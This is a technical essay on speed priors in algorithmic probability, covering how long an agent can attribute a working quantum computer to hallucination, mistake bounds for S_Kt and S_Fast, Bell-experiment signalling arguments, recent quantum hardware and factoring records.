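Finney told Dai that a small quantum computer would show which prior is right, since a working one would favour the universal prior and a failure would favour the speed prior. Dai replied that the experiment would not change the mind of someone who had already adopted the speed prior. She wouldn't bother to build the machine, and if she saw somebody else's working, she would conclude that she had hallucinated it. Dai asked Schmidhuber to correct him if this misrepresented the theory. On Dai's own view, a prior measures how much an agent cares about each world, so she would go on acting as if quantum computing were impossible because she would care more about the worlds in which the experience was a hallucination.

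Dai is right about the first few results, but usually wrong if the results keep coming.

### How long a hallucination can last

Finney's machine must be large enough, because a little extra computing hardly changes the discount on a world that is already slow. Suppose the rest of the agent's world takes 2^60 steps to compute. Directly simulating a 20-qubit machine that performs a million operations adds about 2^40 steps and increases the discount by about a millionth of a bit. Running time therefore gives an agent with S_Kt no reason to doubt that such a machine will work, and the agent would learn almost nothing from seeing it work. With 140 qubits the total rises to about 2^160 steps, so the discount is about 100 bits larger if the machine works than if it doesn't.

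Let L be this additional discount. The rival hypothesis is a hallucination: no such machine works, and some simple process produces the agent's readings. Describing that process takes h extra bits. The hallucination also loses c bits for every result that it fails to predict and the slow world predicts. If the slow world is certain of a yes-or-no result and the hallucination gives it 50%, c is 1. After N results, the hallucination leads by L − h − cN bits, so the slow world overtakes it when

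N > (L − h) / c

The table gives this number for h = 20. The value c = 0.53 is the average loss when one answer has a probability of 90% in the slow world and 50% in the hallucination.

| Bits lost per result, c | Results needed if L = 100 | Results needed if L = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 999,980 |
| 0.53 | about 151 | about 1.9 million |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | about 1 billion |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

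The agent changes its mind abruptly. With L = 100 and c = 1, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the hallucination after 70 results and about 1,000 to 1 against it after 90. A million yes-or-no results take up 125 kilobytes, so even the larger discount is small compared with what a laboratory can record in a day. Under S_Fast, the bits of the hallucination count twice, so the slow world needs only 30 results to catch up in the first case and 499,980 in the second.

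The same arithmetic applies if the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world. Each new result halves the weight of the hallucinations that would have produced all the results so far, so after 80 results the agent has more reason to act for the sake of the slow world.

A geometric penalty can make L far too large for this. With β at 0.999999, as in the earlier examples, the penalty discounts computing one human life within an episode by 3.6 × 10^18 bits. At a million informative results per second, the agent would need about 114,000 years to offset that discount.

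### When the hallucination loses nothing

If somebody discovered a fast way to calculate what the quantum computer prints, a hallucination could include that method. This would increase h by the length of the method and reduce c to zero, and if L were still larger than h, the slow world would never catch up. Pure noise doesn't help the slow world either, since both hypotheses give each result a probability of 50%.

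The choice of test therefore matters. Suppose a colleague multiplies two large random primes and asks the machine to factor the product. The hallucination can skip the factoring by containing the primes from the start. The slow world's program must contain them too, because the colleague's random choice is an event in that world, so c is practically zero. If the numbers come from the digits of π instead, the slow world's program can generate them with almost no extra bits, while the hallucination has to contain their factors, which may take hundreds of bits for each number. A few such results would outweigh a discount of 100 bits. The hallucination could run an ordinary factoring algorithm instead of listing the factors, but it would then incur a runtime discount of its own.

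Dai's other claim, that the agent would not build the machine, holds up better. Before any results, a slow world with L = 100 and h = 20 has a share of about 2^(−80). In the example of the bank's encryption key, an agent with these odds would pay less than 10^(−18) dollars for a perfectly reliable test. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* proves a related result for S_Fast. If the data come from that prior, the probability of finding a shorter description than the best one so far is close to zero. An agent that believed this would see little point in looking for a better theory. It learns from surprising evidence it receives but doesn't seek it out, and the guarantees that follow all apply to a predictor that only receives data.

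### A limit on wrong predictions

The calculation so far compares only two hypotheses, but the agent has infinitely many. Each time the data refute one fast hypothesis, another might become the most probable. One can still put an upper limit on the total number of mistakes.

Take a deterministic world whose program p prints the observations, and let the agent always guess the bit to which S_Kt gives the higher probability. When a guess is wrong, the bit that actually came had at most half of the remaining probability. Each mistake therefore at least halves S_Kt(x), the prior probability of the data so far. S_Kt(x) begins at no more than 1 and cannot fall below the contribution of p, which is 2^(−|p|)/t. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

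|p| + log2 t

For M, the same argument gives a limit of |p|. Slow computation therefore raises the limit on mistakes by the runtime discount. If a deterministic world takes 10^120 steps to compute, the limit is only 399 higher than it would be without the penalty, even if the agent makes trillions of predictions. So an agent can start with odds of 10^120 to 1 against its actual world and still predict nearly everything that happens there.

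If t grows as a power of the amount of data n, then log2 t grows only as the logarithm of n. For example, a 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps to print n bits gives a limit of 1,040 mistakes in the first million predictions and 1,080 in the first trillion. With M, the limit does not grow. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) cites a classical theorem that one minus the probability M assigns to each correct bit, summed over an endless sequence, is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. For k = 1,000, this is about 693 plus the constant.

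### Worlds with chance events

Filan and colleagues prove a more general theorem that also covers worlds with chance events. Let μ be the true probabilities of the data. They require μ to be estimable in polynomial time, which means that some program can compute the probability of any n-bit string, to within a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Let E be the total loss that a well-informed observer, who knows μ, should expect in n predictions. An agent with S_Kt should then expect to lose at most

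2D + 2√(E × D)

more than the observer, where D grows no faster than log n. D is the average value of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)), and so measures how much less probability the agent gave to the data than the observer did.

Suppose each bit is independently a 1 with probability 90%. The observer always guesses 1 and is wrong about 100,000 times in a million. If D is 50, the agent makes at most about 4,600 additional mistakes. If D has doubled by the time the agent has made a trillion predictions, the limit is about 6.3 million, or six per million predictions. In a deterministic world the observer makes no mistakes, so E is zero and the limit is just 2D. This is why the number of errors there is logarithmic.

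The proof shows that S_Kt never gives the data much less probability than μ does. Each possible string of data is assigned an interval on the line from 0 to 1, with width equal to its probability. The bits of a program are read as binary digits, so each additional bit picks out a smaller stretch of the line. A decoding machine prints a bit of data as soon as this stretch fits inside the interval for the string ending in that bit. Wider intervals need fewer digits, so data x have a program of about log2(1/μ(x)) bits, whose weight in M is about μ(x).

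To print n bits, the decoding machine has to compute about 2n probabilities, which takes polynomial time. The reference machine can imitate it with a polynomial slowdown. (The running time also depends on the length of the program, but for typical data that is no more than about n bits.) Dividing the weight by the running time therefore gives

S_Kt(x) ≥ μ(x) / (a polynomial in n)

The logarithm of a polynomial in n is at most proportional to log n, which gives the limit on D. A theorem by Hutter that holds for any prior then converts this into a limit on loss.

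### Where the guarantee stops

Filan and colleagues point out that the constants in their bounds depend on the world. If an ordinary computer directly simulates a quantum universe of 10^90 qubits, the running time may grow only in proportion to the number of observations, so this world can satisfy the polynomial condition. But the first observation takes around 2^(10^90) steps, so the bound allows around 10^90 mistakes, which is too many for it to be useful.

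The guarantee also fails if the running time grows exponentially with the data. Suppose a generator takes four times as long to compute each bit as the one before. Its program loses two bits of weight per observation to running time. A program that treats the data as coin flips loses only one, because it has to contain the outcomes. The coin-flip hypothesis therefore gains about one bit per observation on the generator, and leads by roughly 1,000 bits after 1,000 observations. The agent gives each value of the next bit a probability of about 50% forever, while an agent with M soon learns the generator. In general, if the slow world loses r bits per observation to running time and its rival loses c bits to wrong predictions, the slow world can overtake only if c is larger than r.

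An agent can do much worse than guess. This happens on the string that always continues with the bit the agent thinks less likely, as in the argument that S_Kt is not computable in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues prove that one can compute S_Fast to within 1% in exponential time, so the string can also be computed in exponential time. An agent that relies on the 1% approximation mispredicts every bit. Yet the string has a fairly short program, so an agent with M would make only a limited number of mistakes on it. The polynomial condition therefore can't simply be dropped, although a weaker one, between polynomial and exponential, might be enough. The world in this example is unusual, because it has to include a copy of the agent's own calculations.

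Between these extremes, learning can still succeed, but more slowly. If a deterministic world takes 2^√n steps to print n bits, running time adds at most 1,000 mistakes in a million predictions and 10,000 in a hundred million, so the proportion of mistakes still shrinks to zero. Filan and colleagues note that S_Kt converges to the true probabilities if the ratio μ(x)/S_Kt(x) grows more slowly than exponentially. A prior that treats all data as fair coin flips shows why exponential growth is too fast. It gives every n-bit string a probability of 2^(−n), so μ(x) is never more than 2^n times larger, yet the prior never learns anything.

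Simulating a quantum computer takes time exponential in the number of qubits, not in the amount of data. Each added qubit increases the discount by about one bit, once, no matter how many times the larger machine is run. The evidence can therefore exceed the discount if c is above zero for real machines, which depends on the experiments.

### Chance under S_Fast

For S_Fast, Filan and colleagues have a guarantee only for deterministic worlds that take polynomial time. There the limit on mistakes is 2|p| + log2 t, apart from a constant. With chance events, the decoding argument breaks down, because every bit of the program counts twice. It then yields only

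S_Fast(x) ≥ μ(x)² / (a polynomial in n)

and this allows D to grow as fast as the number of random bits in the data. For n fair coin flips, that makes the bound at least as large as the worst possible loss.

In their conference abstract, Filan and colleagues leave the predictive properties of S_Fast open. In the longer version, they give the theorem on deterministic worlds and say they suspect the result for chance events is false. Nobody seems to have published a proof or a counterexample since.

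A rough calculation suggests how S_Fast might fail. Suppose that S_Fast(x) is close to μ(x)² and that each bit of the data is a 1 with probability 90%. The weights of the two possible next bits are then in the ratio 0.81 to 0.01, so after rescaling the agent gives the 1 a probability of 98.8%. It still guesses the same bit as the observer, but it would turn down a bet that wins $20 on a 0 and loses $1 on a 1. The bet is worth $1.10 on average, but the agent expects to lose about 74 cents. If it were offered this bet at every step, its losses relative to the observer would grow in proportion to n. To turn this into a counterexample, somebody would have to show that the approximation is accurate enough at each step. If it is, the doubled penalty on length causes the failure, because S_Kt has the same runtime penalty and does not have this problem.

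### An endless world with no prior weight

These guarantees are odd because an agent normally can't learn a truth that it starts out giving zero probability. Under S_Kt and S_Fast, program weights fall towards zero over an endless history, so a world that goes on forever has a prior probability of zero. Cohen, who had to deal with this problem when designing his own agent, has called the good loss bounds for speed priors surprising.

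This is because the agent never has to predict an endless history all at once. After n observations, only their prior probability matters, and it is positive. A program that takes n² steps to produce n observations loses about 40 bits of prior weight by the millionth observation and another 40 by the trillionth. Each mistake requires a loss of at least one bit, so this slow decline allows very few mistakes. If the weight instead fell by a fixed factor with every observation, mistakes could continue at a steady rate, as in the world with the ever slower generator.

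The agent does need to average over all its hypotheses. Suppose all its hypotheses are deterministic and it trusts only the heaviest one at each moment. If the true hypothesis has a fixed weight w, at most 1/w rivals can ever be heavier, and each is ruled out by its first mistake, so the agent makes at most 1/w mistakes. If w falls towards zero, the number of rivals has no such limit, and a new one may take over each time the last one fails. Cohen says that an agent can cope with a falling weight or with trusting a single hypothesis, but not with both. His design trusts a single hypothesis, so it needs the fixed weights that his geometric penalty provides.

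### Learning within a time limit

An agent that computes S_Kt directly needs far more computing time than the worlds it studies. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, give a conditional answer to whether a practical reasoner could learn as well as such an agent.

Hirahara and Nanashima construct a learner that predicts the output of any unknown program of s bits that runs for at most t steps and prints a series of n-bit strings. The program may toss coins. The learner is given s and t, and predicts each string from the ones before it. It runs in time polynomial in t, and succeeds if its probabilities are within ε of the true ones at all but a fraction δ of the positions. The number of strings it needs is at most proportional to s × n²/(ε^6 δ^5), apart from logarithmic factors. A variant that is also given the length of the series in advance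 needs only about s/(ε²δ) strings, which is on the order of a million for a 1,000-bit program with ε and δ both 0.1, but its running time grows quickly as δ shrinks.

Apart from the logarithmic factors, neither of these amounts of data depends on t, because the learner uses a sharp time limit instead of a 1/t penalty. It weights programs by length alone if they finish within t steps, and ignores the rest. A world that takes nearly t steps therefore needs no more data to learn than one that takes a thousand, though the learner has to do more computing. If the result applies, a reasoner with a limited budget can learn efficiently without a prior that penalises slow worlds, but it has to choose its budget in advance. Filan and colleagues make the same point about Vladimir Vovk's 1989 method, which runs in polynomial time but, unlike S_Kt, can only predict worlds within a time limit fixed beforehand.

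*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains how the learner works. Earlier algorithms could extrapolate data, but their running time grew exponentially with the data's computational depth. Computational depth, a relative of Bennett's logical depth, is the number of bits by which the shortest description that runs quickly exceeds the shortest description of any kind. Data from a program of s bits can have a depth of about s, so for a 1,000-bit program the earlier algorithms might need around 2^1000 steps. Hirahara and Nanashima cut the history into blocks and let every candidate program for the current block read the earlier blocks without counting them towards its length. A version of the slow growth law limits the total depth across all blocks to about s bits, so most blocks add very little depth and the learner can extrapolate them in polynomial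 time.

All this assumes that a fast algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. The assumption is probably false, because it implies that there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on such functions. If they exist, a short, fast program can produce data that look random to every efficient learner. An ideal agent with S_Kt would soon learn a world generated this way, since it would have almost no runtime discount, but no practical reasoner could learn it.

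Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without any such assumption, that an efficient algorithm can predict single bits to a fixed accuracy exactly when an efficient algorithm can compress the data block by block. They show that one family of algorithms then succeeds wherever any efficient algorithm could. Others have found fast predictors for narrower classes of data. For example, *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) gives fast predictors for highly repetitive deterministic sequences, with limits on their mistakes.

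*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has to classify items but never has to predict them, so one-way functions do not rule out success. The learner sees a series of T items, which may depend on one another in complicated ways, and labels each one 0 or 1 before it learns the right answer. An unknown polynomial-time process generates the items, and a fixed rule determines the right answers. The rule belongs to a known class with VC dimension d, meaning that d is the largest number of items that rules in the class can classify in every possible way.

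If d is fixed, a single algorithm handles every such process in polynomial time, given a subroutine that finds a rule consistent with the answers so far. The expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

d log T + d × K² × 2^K

where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the items within the time limit. The second term does not grow with T, but for a process of only 100 bits and d = 1 it is already about 10^34. A learner with exponential computing time can reduce that term to d × K, or about 100.

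## What quantum experiments say about the discounted worlds

Nobody can check most of what a speed prior implies about very large, old or populous worlds, but two of the implications concern quantum events in laboratories. The first is S_Fast's implication that a short, fast generator determines the apparently random results of quantum measurements. The second is that worlds with large working quantum computers get little weight under both S_Fast and S_Kt, unless some faster program prints the same results. Experiments on entangled particles provide evidence about the first implication, and recent quantum hardware provides evidence about the second.

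### Bell experiments

In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that a certain kind of hidden mechanism cannot reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. In the simplest experiment based on his theorem, a source sends one particle of an entangled pair to Alice and the other to Bob, who is far away. Each randomly picks one of two detector settings, 0 or 1, and gets a result, also 0 or 1. They win the round if their results agree, unless both picked setting 1, in which case they win if their results differ.

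If each particle carries instructions that fix its result for either setting, and nothing passes between the two sides, Alice and Bob win at most 75% of the time on average. This is because no set of instructions wins for all four combinations of settings. Quantum mechanics allows about 85%. In 2015 several laboratories beat the 75% limit in experiments that closed the main loopholes.

In *Randomness?*, Landsman (2019) explains how a deterministic theory can still account for this. In Bohmian mechanics, Alice's setting can have an instant but hidden effect on Bob's result. In Gerard 't Hooft's theory, the hidden state of the world determines the settings as well as the results, so Alice and Bob don't choose their settings freely.

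A program that computes a whole world can easily let Alice's measurement setting affect Bob's result. Even if they are light-years apart in that world, their data can be stored side by side in the computer's memory. Bell experiments therefore don't refute Schmidhuber's hidden generator, which he thought might link distant particles anyway. But if Alice and Bob choose their settings freely, the experiments do imply that the generator passes information from one side to the other. The generator becomes hard to defend if this hidden signal would let people send messages faster than light.

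### Compressible results

In ordinary quantum mechanics, Bob can't send Alice a message this way, because she gets 0s and 1s in the same proportions whatever he does with his detector. Yurtsever (1999), in *Quantum Mechanics and Algorithmic Randomness*, considered another property of her results that Bob might control, their compressibility. A string is compressible if a program much shorter than the string can print it.

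In Yurtsever's set-up, Alice and Bob measure along an agreed axis and label their results so that they get identical strings. Suppose these strings are compressible, and Bob uses them to send Alice a message, with each long block of measurements carrying one bit. To send a 0, he keeps to the agreed axis, and Alice receives a compressible block. To send a 1, he changes the axis at every measurement, following random numbers from a source such as a roulette wheel. Yurtsever argues that this destroys the pattern in Alice's block too. She will sometimes misjudge a block, because no algorithm can recognise every compressible string, but a suitable code can make errors in the message as rare as Bob likes. So if faster-than-light messages are impossible, the probability that quantum results are compressible must shrink to zero as the blocks get longer.

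This argument would exclude generators that no practical statistical test could detect. Yurtsever's example is a generator with a one-megabyte seed. An observer would have to see 2^(2^23) + 1 sequences to be sure of exposing it by seeing the same sequence twice.

The weak point is the claim that Bob's random axes destroy the pattern at Alice's end. A generator might fix Alice's results without regard to Bob's settings and adjust only Bob's results. Her block would then stay as compressible as before, and a message could at best travel from Alice to Bob. Yurtsever promised a fuller proof, but Landsman notes that it never appeared. He adds that a lack of randomness may not be enough for signalling, which requires the proportions of Alice's results to depend on Bob's settings. Separately, Shahbazi (2017), in *The algorithmic randomness of quantum measurements*, distinguishes a source from the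 strings it produces. A source that follows no algorithm can still print a compressible string, as when a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row.

Dai (2002), in *Schmidhuber II implies FTL communications*, brought Yurtsever's paper to the everything-list. If a short program generates apparent quantum randomness, as Schmidhuber's theory with limited computing resources predicts, then faster-than-light communication should be possible. The archived reply to Dai came from another member, Osher Doctorow, who had long favoured the idea and welcomed the argument. Schmidhuber doesn't seem to have answered. He could have accepted the conclusion, since a Great Programmer need not be bound by the speed of light, but he would then have been predicting faster-than-light communication, which is much stranger than his forecast about neutrons.

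### Extracting the hidden signal

Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016) give an explicit protocol in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* and prove that it works. They assume that an algorithm determines Bob's result in round n, B(x, y, n), from Alice's setting x, his own setting y and n. Alice's result is A(x, y, n). If the results exceed Bell's limit in the long run, at least one of A and B, say B, must depend on the distant setting in infinitely many rounds.

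If Bob knew the program for B, he could look for a setting y at which B(0, y, n) and B(1, y, n) differ. He would use that setting and read off Alice's x from his result. Since he doesn't know the program, he has to learn it.

In some rounds, Alice and Bob use settings they agreed on beforehand, so Bob knows both settings and sees his result. From a list of all the programs that run within a time limit t, he adopts the first that matches all of these rounds so far. Whenever it fails, he moves on to the next one that fits. The right program is on the list, so he switches only finitely many times. In the other rounds, Alice uses the bits of her message as settings, and Bob decodes them with his current program.

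Bob also has to avoid learning a program that works only in the learning rounds. If these were always the odd rounds, he might settle on a program that is right in odd rounds and wrong in even ones. Alice and Bob therefore mix the rounds according to a schedule that no gambler limited to time t could win unlimited money by betting on. Bendersky and colleagues show that an algorithm with somewhat more time than t can produce such a schedule. Alice and Bob can't toss coins instead, because they are testing a world that contains only algorithms.

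Bob never knows for certain that he has found the right program, and nobody can calculate in advance how many rounds he will need. But the number is finite, so if Alice is far enough away, he has her message before any light from her could reach him. For example, if he needs a trillion rounds at a million per second, they take about 11.6 days, so Alice must be more than 11.6 light-days away.

The protocol works only if Alice and Bob know an upper limit on the generator's running time, because no method can learn every computable function. Fast generators are therefore the easiest to learn. Schmidhuber had told Dai that S_Fast adds only the requirement that the generator be fast, which is exactly what Alice and Bob need. A short generator also helps them. There are roughly 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and a learning round typically eliminates about half of the wrong programs whose output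 looks like coin flips, so a few hundred rounds should give Bob enough data to find a 100-bit generator. He would still need to run some 10^30 programs, which is far beyond any present computer but is only a practical obstacle.

Bendersky and colleagues defend the time limit on physical grounds. A system of mass m can perform at most 2mc²/πħ steps per second, or about 5 × 10^50 for a kilogram of matter, by the same theorem Lloyd used for the universe. This limit applies to a generator made of matter in our world, but Schmidhuber's generator runs on the computer that produces our world. We don't know how many steps that computer can take between one event in our world and the next.

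Landsman mentions another way out: if an algorithm chooses Alice's settings or Bob's, there is a model that reproduces their results with no hidden signal. In a world that a program computes completely, an algorithm ultimately determines everything, including the settings. The generator could therefore work out the settings in advance, but it would have to do so even when they depend on Alice's whims or the light of a distant star.

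Deterministic theories that put the randomness into the initial conditions, such as Bohmian mechanics, help a defender of S_Fast less. Landsman argues that they only move the randomness from the results to the starting state. A program for such a world must contain a long list of random starting values, and S_Fast penalises those bits as heavily as it penalises the outcomes of coin flips.

Nobody seems to have run the protocol with a fast generator in mind. For now, the case against a fast generator that doesn't anticipate the settings is about as strong as the case against faster-than-light messages. The argument doesn't affect S_Kt, because an agent with S_Kt has no reason to expect a generator.

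### Quantum computers in late 2026

The discount for quantum computers does apply under S_Kt, at about one bit per qubit if no shortcut exists. IBM (2026) announced in July a computation on 70 logical qubits, carried out with the University of Chicago. A logical qubit is spread over several physical ones so that the machine can detect or correct errors. The computation used 2,415 operations on pairs of logical qubits and 468 T gates, a type of operation that makes quantum circuits hard for ordinary computers to simulate. It took about 15 minutes, while the leading classical methods would have taken infeasibly long. The researchers also established a lower bound on how accurately the machine ran the circuit, which is very difficult for hard random circuits.

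Simulating this machine directly takes an ordinary computer roughly 2^81.5 steps, because it has to update 2^70 amplitudes about 2,900 times. On its own, the machine therefore gets a discount of about 82 bits. If the rest of the agent's world takes 2^60 steps, the machine adds about 21.5 bits to the world's discount. If the rest takes 10^120 steps, the machine adds practically nothing. For an agent that accepts such a large universe, running time is no reason to doubt quantum computers until they have nearly 400 logical qubits.

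Even a discount of 21.5 bits doesn't last long. A typical random circuit prints some strings more often than others, in a pattern that is very hard to calculate. For an agent that can calculate it, as an ideal agent can, each error-free run favours the quantum world over a hallucination in which all strings are equally likely by an average of

(1 − γ) / ln 2 ≈ 0.61 bits

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. About 36 clean runs would therefore outweigh the discount. IBM's circuits have additional structure for detecting errors, so the exact figure for them may be different. The error checks themselves count for less with this agent than they do with physicists, since a hallucination can easily include strings that pass them.

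Some impressive experiments have almost no bearing on the discount. SciTechDaily's *Quantum Computers Just Reached the Holy Grail* (2025) describes a test by Daniel Lidar's team on two 127-qubit IBM processors. The team used a version of Simon's problem, in which a player has to find a hidden string by examining as few values of a function as possible. The quantum machine's lead roughly doubled with each added variable, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about classical algorithms. But the lead is over a player who doesn't know the string. A program that computes the researchers' world contains the string, because they put it into the experiment, so the program can use it to print suitable results quickly.

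Tests of quantum memory have a similar limitation, because an ordinary computer can quickly simulate most of their operations. In the test of Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios machine, the true discount is therefore far below 98 bits. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports that Helios had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking, against 772 for Google's Willow chip. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) notes that this figure is for storage, and that errors were about ten times as common in a simple operation between two logical qubits. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) describes an error-correcting system of 448 atoms. Counted naively at one bit per atom, its discount would exceed the 399 bits for the universe, but much of its work is also error correction that an ordinary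 computer can simulate.

These results matter more as evidence about larger machines. Helios's logical errors fell by a factor of about 12 with each step up to a larger code. Quantinuum expects that, if this continues, 30,000 physical qubits will provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. A hard computation on those logical qubits would have a discount of more than 100 bits.

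Progress in factoring has been much slower. Experimenters used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001, and nobody seems to have taken it far beyond numbers of that size. *China breaks RSA encryption with a quantum computer, threatening global data security* reports that a team at Shanghai University factored a 22-bit number on a quantum machine in 2024. But the team used quantum annealing, which lacks the speed advantage of Shor's algorithm. An ordinary computer can factor any 22-bit number by trying at most 309 primes, so the result is no evidence against the discount. Nobody has yet seriously tested Schmidhuber's remaining forecast, that universal quantum computers won't break codes.

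The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise will defeat quantum error correction in principle. A twelvefold drop in errors with each larger code is evidence against this, at least for memory and at the present scale. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder raises a more practical objection, which Dir.bg's *Квантовата еуфория* summarises. She admits she was wrong to predict that excitement about quantum computing would fade by 2024, but she still thinks machines with superconducting circuits will have trouble beyond roughly 1,000 qubits. They produce too much heat for one cooling system, and errors multiply when several systems are connected. If she is right, the failure won't support a speed prior, because these problems would arise whether or not an ordinary computer could simulate the qubits. The prior would gain support if machines broke down just when their results became too slow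 for an ordinary computer to calculate, and kept breaking down however well engineers controlled the heat and noise.

### Why speedups need structure

Whether a quantum world has a fast substitute depends partly on what its quantum computers are doing. In November 2026 an AI system at the company Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about quantum speedups that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the proof rules out a class of speedups that few experts had believed in. In such a speedup, a quantum computer would answer a yes-or-no question about a huge number of random bits with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer would need.

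The theorem is about polynomials in n variables whose values always lie between 0 and 1 when each variable is 0 or 1. If such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies enough from input to input, at least one variable has a noticeable influence on that value. This influence may shrink as d grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/d, however many variables there are.

If a quantum computer reads its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit and substitute its value, which leaves a simpler polynomial. It repeats this until the polynomial hardly varies, then uses the polynomial's average value as its estimate. By the theorem, this takes at most some fixed power of T reads and gives a good estimate for most inputs. Swayne (2026) concludes in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles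 Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that an exponential advantage in reads requires structure.

Shor's algorithm uses such structure. It turns factoring into finding the period of a repeating sequence, which a quantum computer can do without examining the terms one by one. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) gives Shor's algorithm as the standard contrast to the unstructured case.

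The quantum advantage was already known to be limited for algorithms that have to work on every possible input. Microsoft (2020) describes a proof by Robin Kothari, Aaronson and two colleagues that the advantage in these unstructured problems is at most a fourth power. Ignoring constant factors, an ordinary computer can replace a million quantum reads of the input with at most 10^24 of its own. If reading took up all the time, the quantum world would have a fast substitute whose discount was at most 60 bits larger than the discount for the quantum reads alone, however many qubits the machine had.

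But these theorems count only reads, whereas a speed prior counts every step of computation. A program that simulates IBM's circuit already contains the whole circuit, so it needs no reads, yet it may need 2^70 steps or more. IBM's machine also prints samples, while the new theorem covers only yes-or-no answers. The proof therefore leaves mostly open how many steps it takes to simulate a quantum world. As Aaronson says, it doesn't undermine the existing demonstrations of quantum advantage.

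The structure a quantum computer exploits often comes from a secret that somebody built into the problem, such as Simon's hidden string or a pair of primes. A program can contain that secret from the start.

### Who factored the number?

Suppose a company multiplies two secret random primes and publishes the 2,048-bit product. A week later, a laboratory announces the factors. It may have used a quantum computer, secretly run an enormous classical computation, or received the primes from someone who leaked them.

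UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* reports that a quantum computer would need 22,593 "cat qubits", a type of superconducting qubit, and about three days to crack RSA-2048. Nobody has such a machine. The estimate assumes qubits that avoid one kind of error for an average of 100 years, while the best average so far is 44 minutes. If the average were about an hour, the computer would need 45,000 qubits. Directly simulating the 22,593-qubit computer would take at least 2^22,593 steps. Simulating only its logical qubits would take far fewer steps, but still more than 2^1000.

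The best-known classical method for factoring large numbers is the number field sieve. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Eric Lu used it in September to factor an 862-bit number. This took about 4,900 days on a single graphics processor, or the equivalent on many. By the standard formula for the sieve, a 2,048-bit number takes nearly 10^11 times as much work, so a billion of these processors would need more than a thousand years. Cryptographers usually put the work for a 2,048-bit number at around 2^112 steps.

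A world in which somebody leaks the primes requires almost no computation. Its program already contains the primes, multiplying them takes about a million steps, and somebody then copies the primes.

| Explanation | Steps it adds | Added discount in a world of 2^60 steps | Added discount in a universe of 10^120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer | at least 2^22,593 | at least 22,533 bits | at least 22,194 bits |
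| Secret classical computation | about 2^112 | about 52 bits | practically none |
| Leaked factors | about 2^20 | practically none | practically none |

Suppose journalists have visited the laboratory and seen what looks like a working quantum computer. If it ignored running time, the agent would give 90% to the quantum computer, 1% to the secret computation and 9% to a leak. In a universe of 10^120 steps, S_Kt practically eliminates the quantum computer and leaves the odds between the other two unchanged, so the leak gets 90% and the secret computation 10%. In the world of 2^60 steps, the probability of the secret computation becomes negligible too, and the agent is practically certain there was a leak.

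The primes could leak without anyone stealing them if the program that computes the world copied them directly to the laboratory's display, without simulating what happens inside the machine. Guarding the company's safe would make a leak by a person less likely, but it wouldn't affect this kind of leak.

To exclude both versions, the laboratory should take its numbers from the binary digits of π, in successive blocks of 2,048 bits. Some of these are easy to factor, but in about half of all numbers of this length, the second-largest prime factor has more than 430 bits. A program that avoids factoring must therefore contain more than 400 bits for each such number. If describing the sieve takes 5,000 bits and running it adds another 52, 13 such numbers are enough to make the leak less probable than the sieve.

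People could then rule out a secret run of the sieve by asking the laboratory to factor longer numbers and timing the answers. Doubling the length to 4,096 bits multiplies the sieve's work by nearly a trillion but multiplies the work of Shor's algorithm by only about eight. If the laboratory still answered within weeks, most people would conclude that it had a quantum computer.

The agent would conclude that the world's program runs the sieve and shows the result on the display, because a program can do any amount of work between one moment of the laboratory's time and the next. At 4,096 bits the sieve takes about 2^152 steps, which is still vastly fewer than a direct simulation of Shor's algorithm would take, and the gap widens as the numbers get longer. Factoring can therefore persuade the agent that nobody leaked the factors, but not that the laboratory has a quantum computer. To show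 that it has one, the laboratory would need a task with no known shortcut, closer to IBM's circuits than to factoring.

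## Which errors no evidence can reach

An agent that thinks the world's program runs the sieve can still predict every factor the laboratory publishes. It is wrong only about what happens inside the machine. The agent receives no signal that would correct this error, and the loss bounds of Filan and colleagues don't count it because they concern only predictions of the next bit.

The same holds for any two programs that print the same observations. Both fit whatever the agent sees, so more evidence can change the odds between them only through the extra time each program takes to print it.

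### A search that has not finished

Suppose two equally long programs, A and B, print the same observations during their first 2^20 (about a million) steps. A then prints a default answer of 100 zeros. B instead runs a search that takes 2^60 steps and prints the result, a 100-bit string that begins with a 1.

Before the search, the agent gives both programs equal weight. For the next bit, the steps of the search count too. A's weight is then about 2^(−|A|)/2^20 and B's about 2^(−|B|)/2^60, so S_Kt favours the default answer by a factor of

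2^60 / 2^20 = 2^40

If these were the only two programs, M would give each answer a probability of 50%. S_Kt gives B's answer a probability of about one in a trillion, a penalty of 40 bits.

No earlier observation could have helped the agent, because any observation that fitted B also fitted A. The shared history affects the discount only through its running time. If the history had taken 2^40 steps, the search would have made B about 2^20 times slower than A, and the discount would have been 20 bits.

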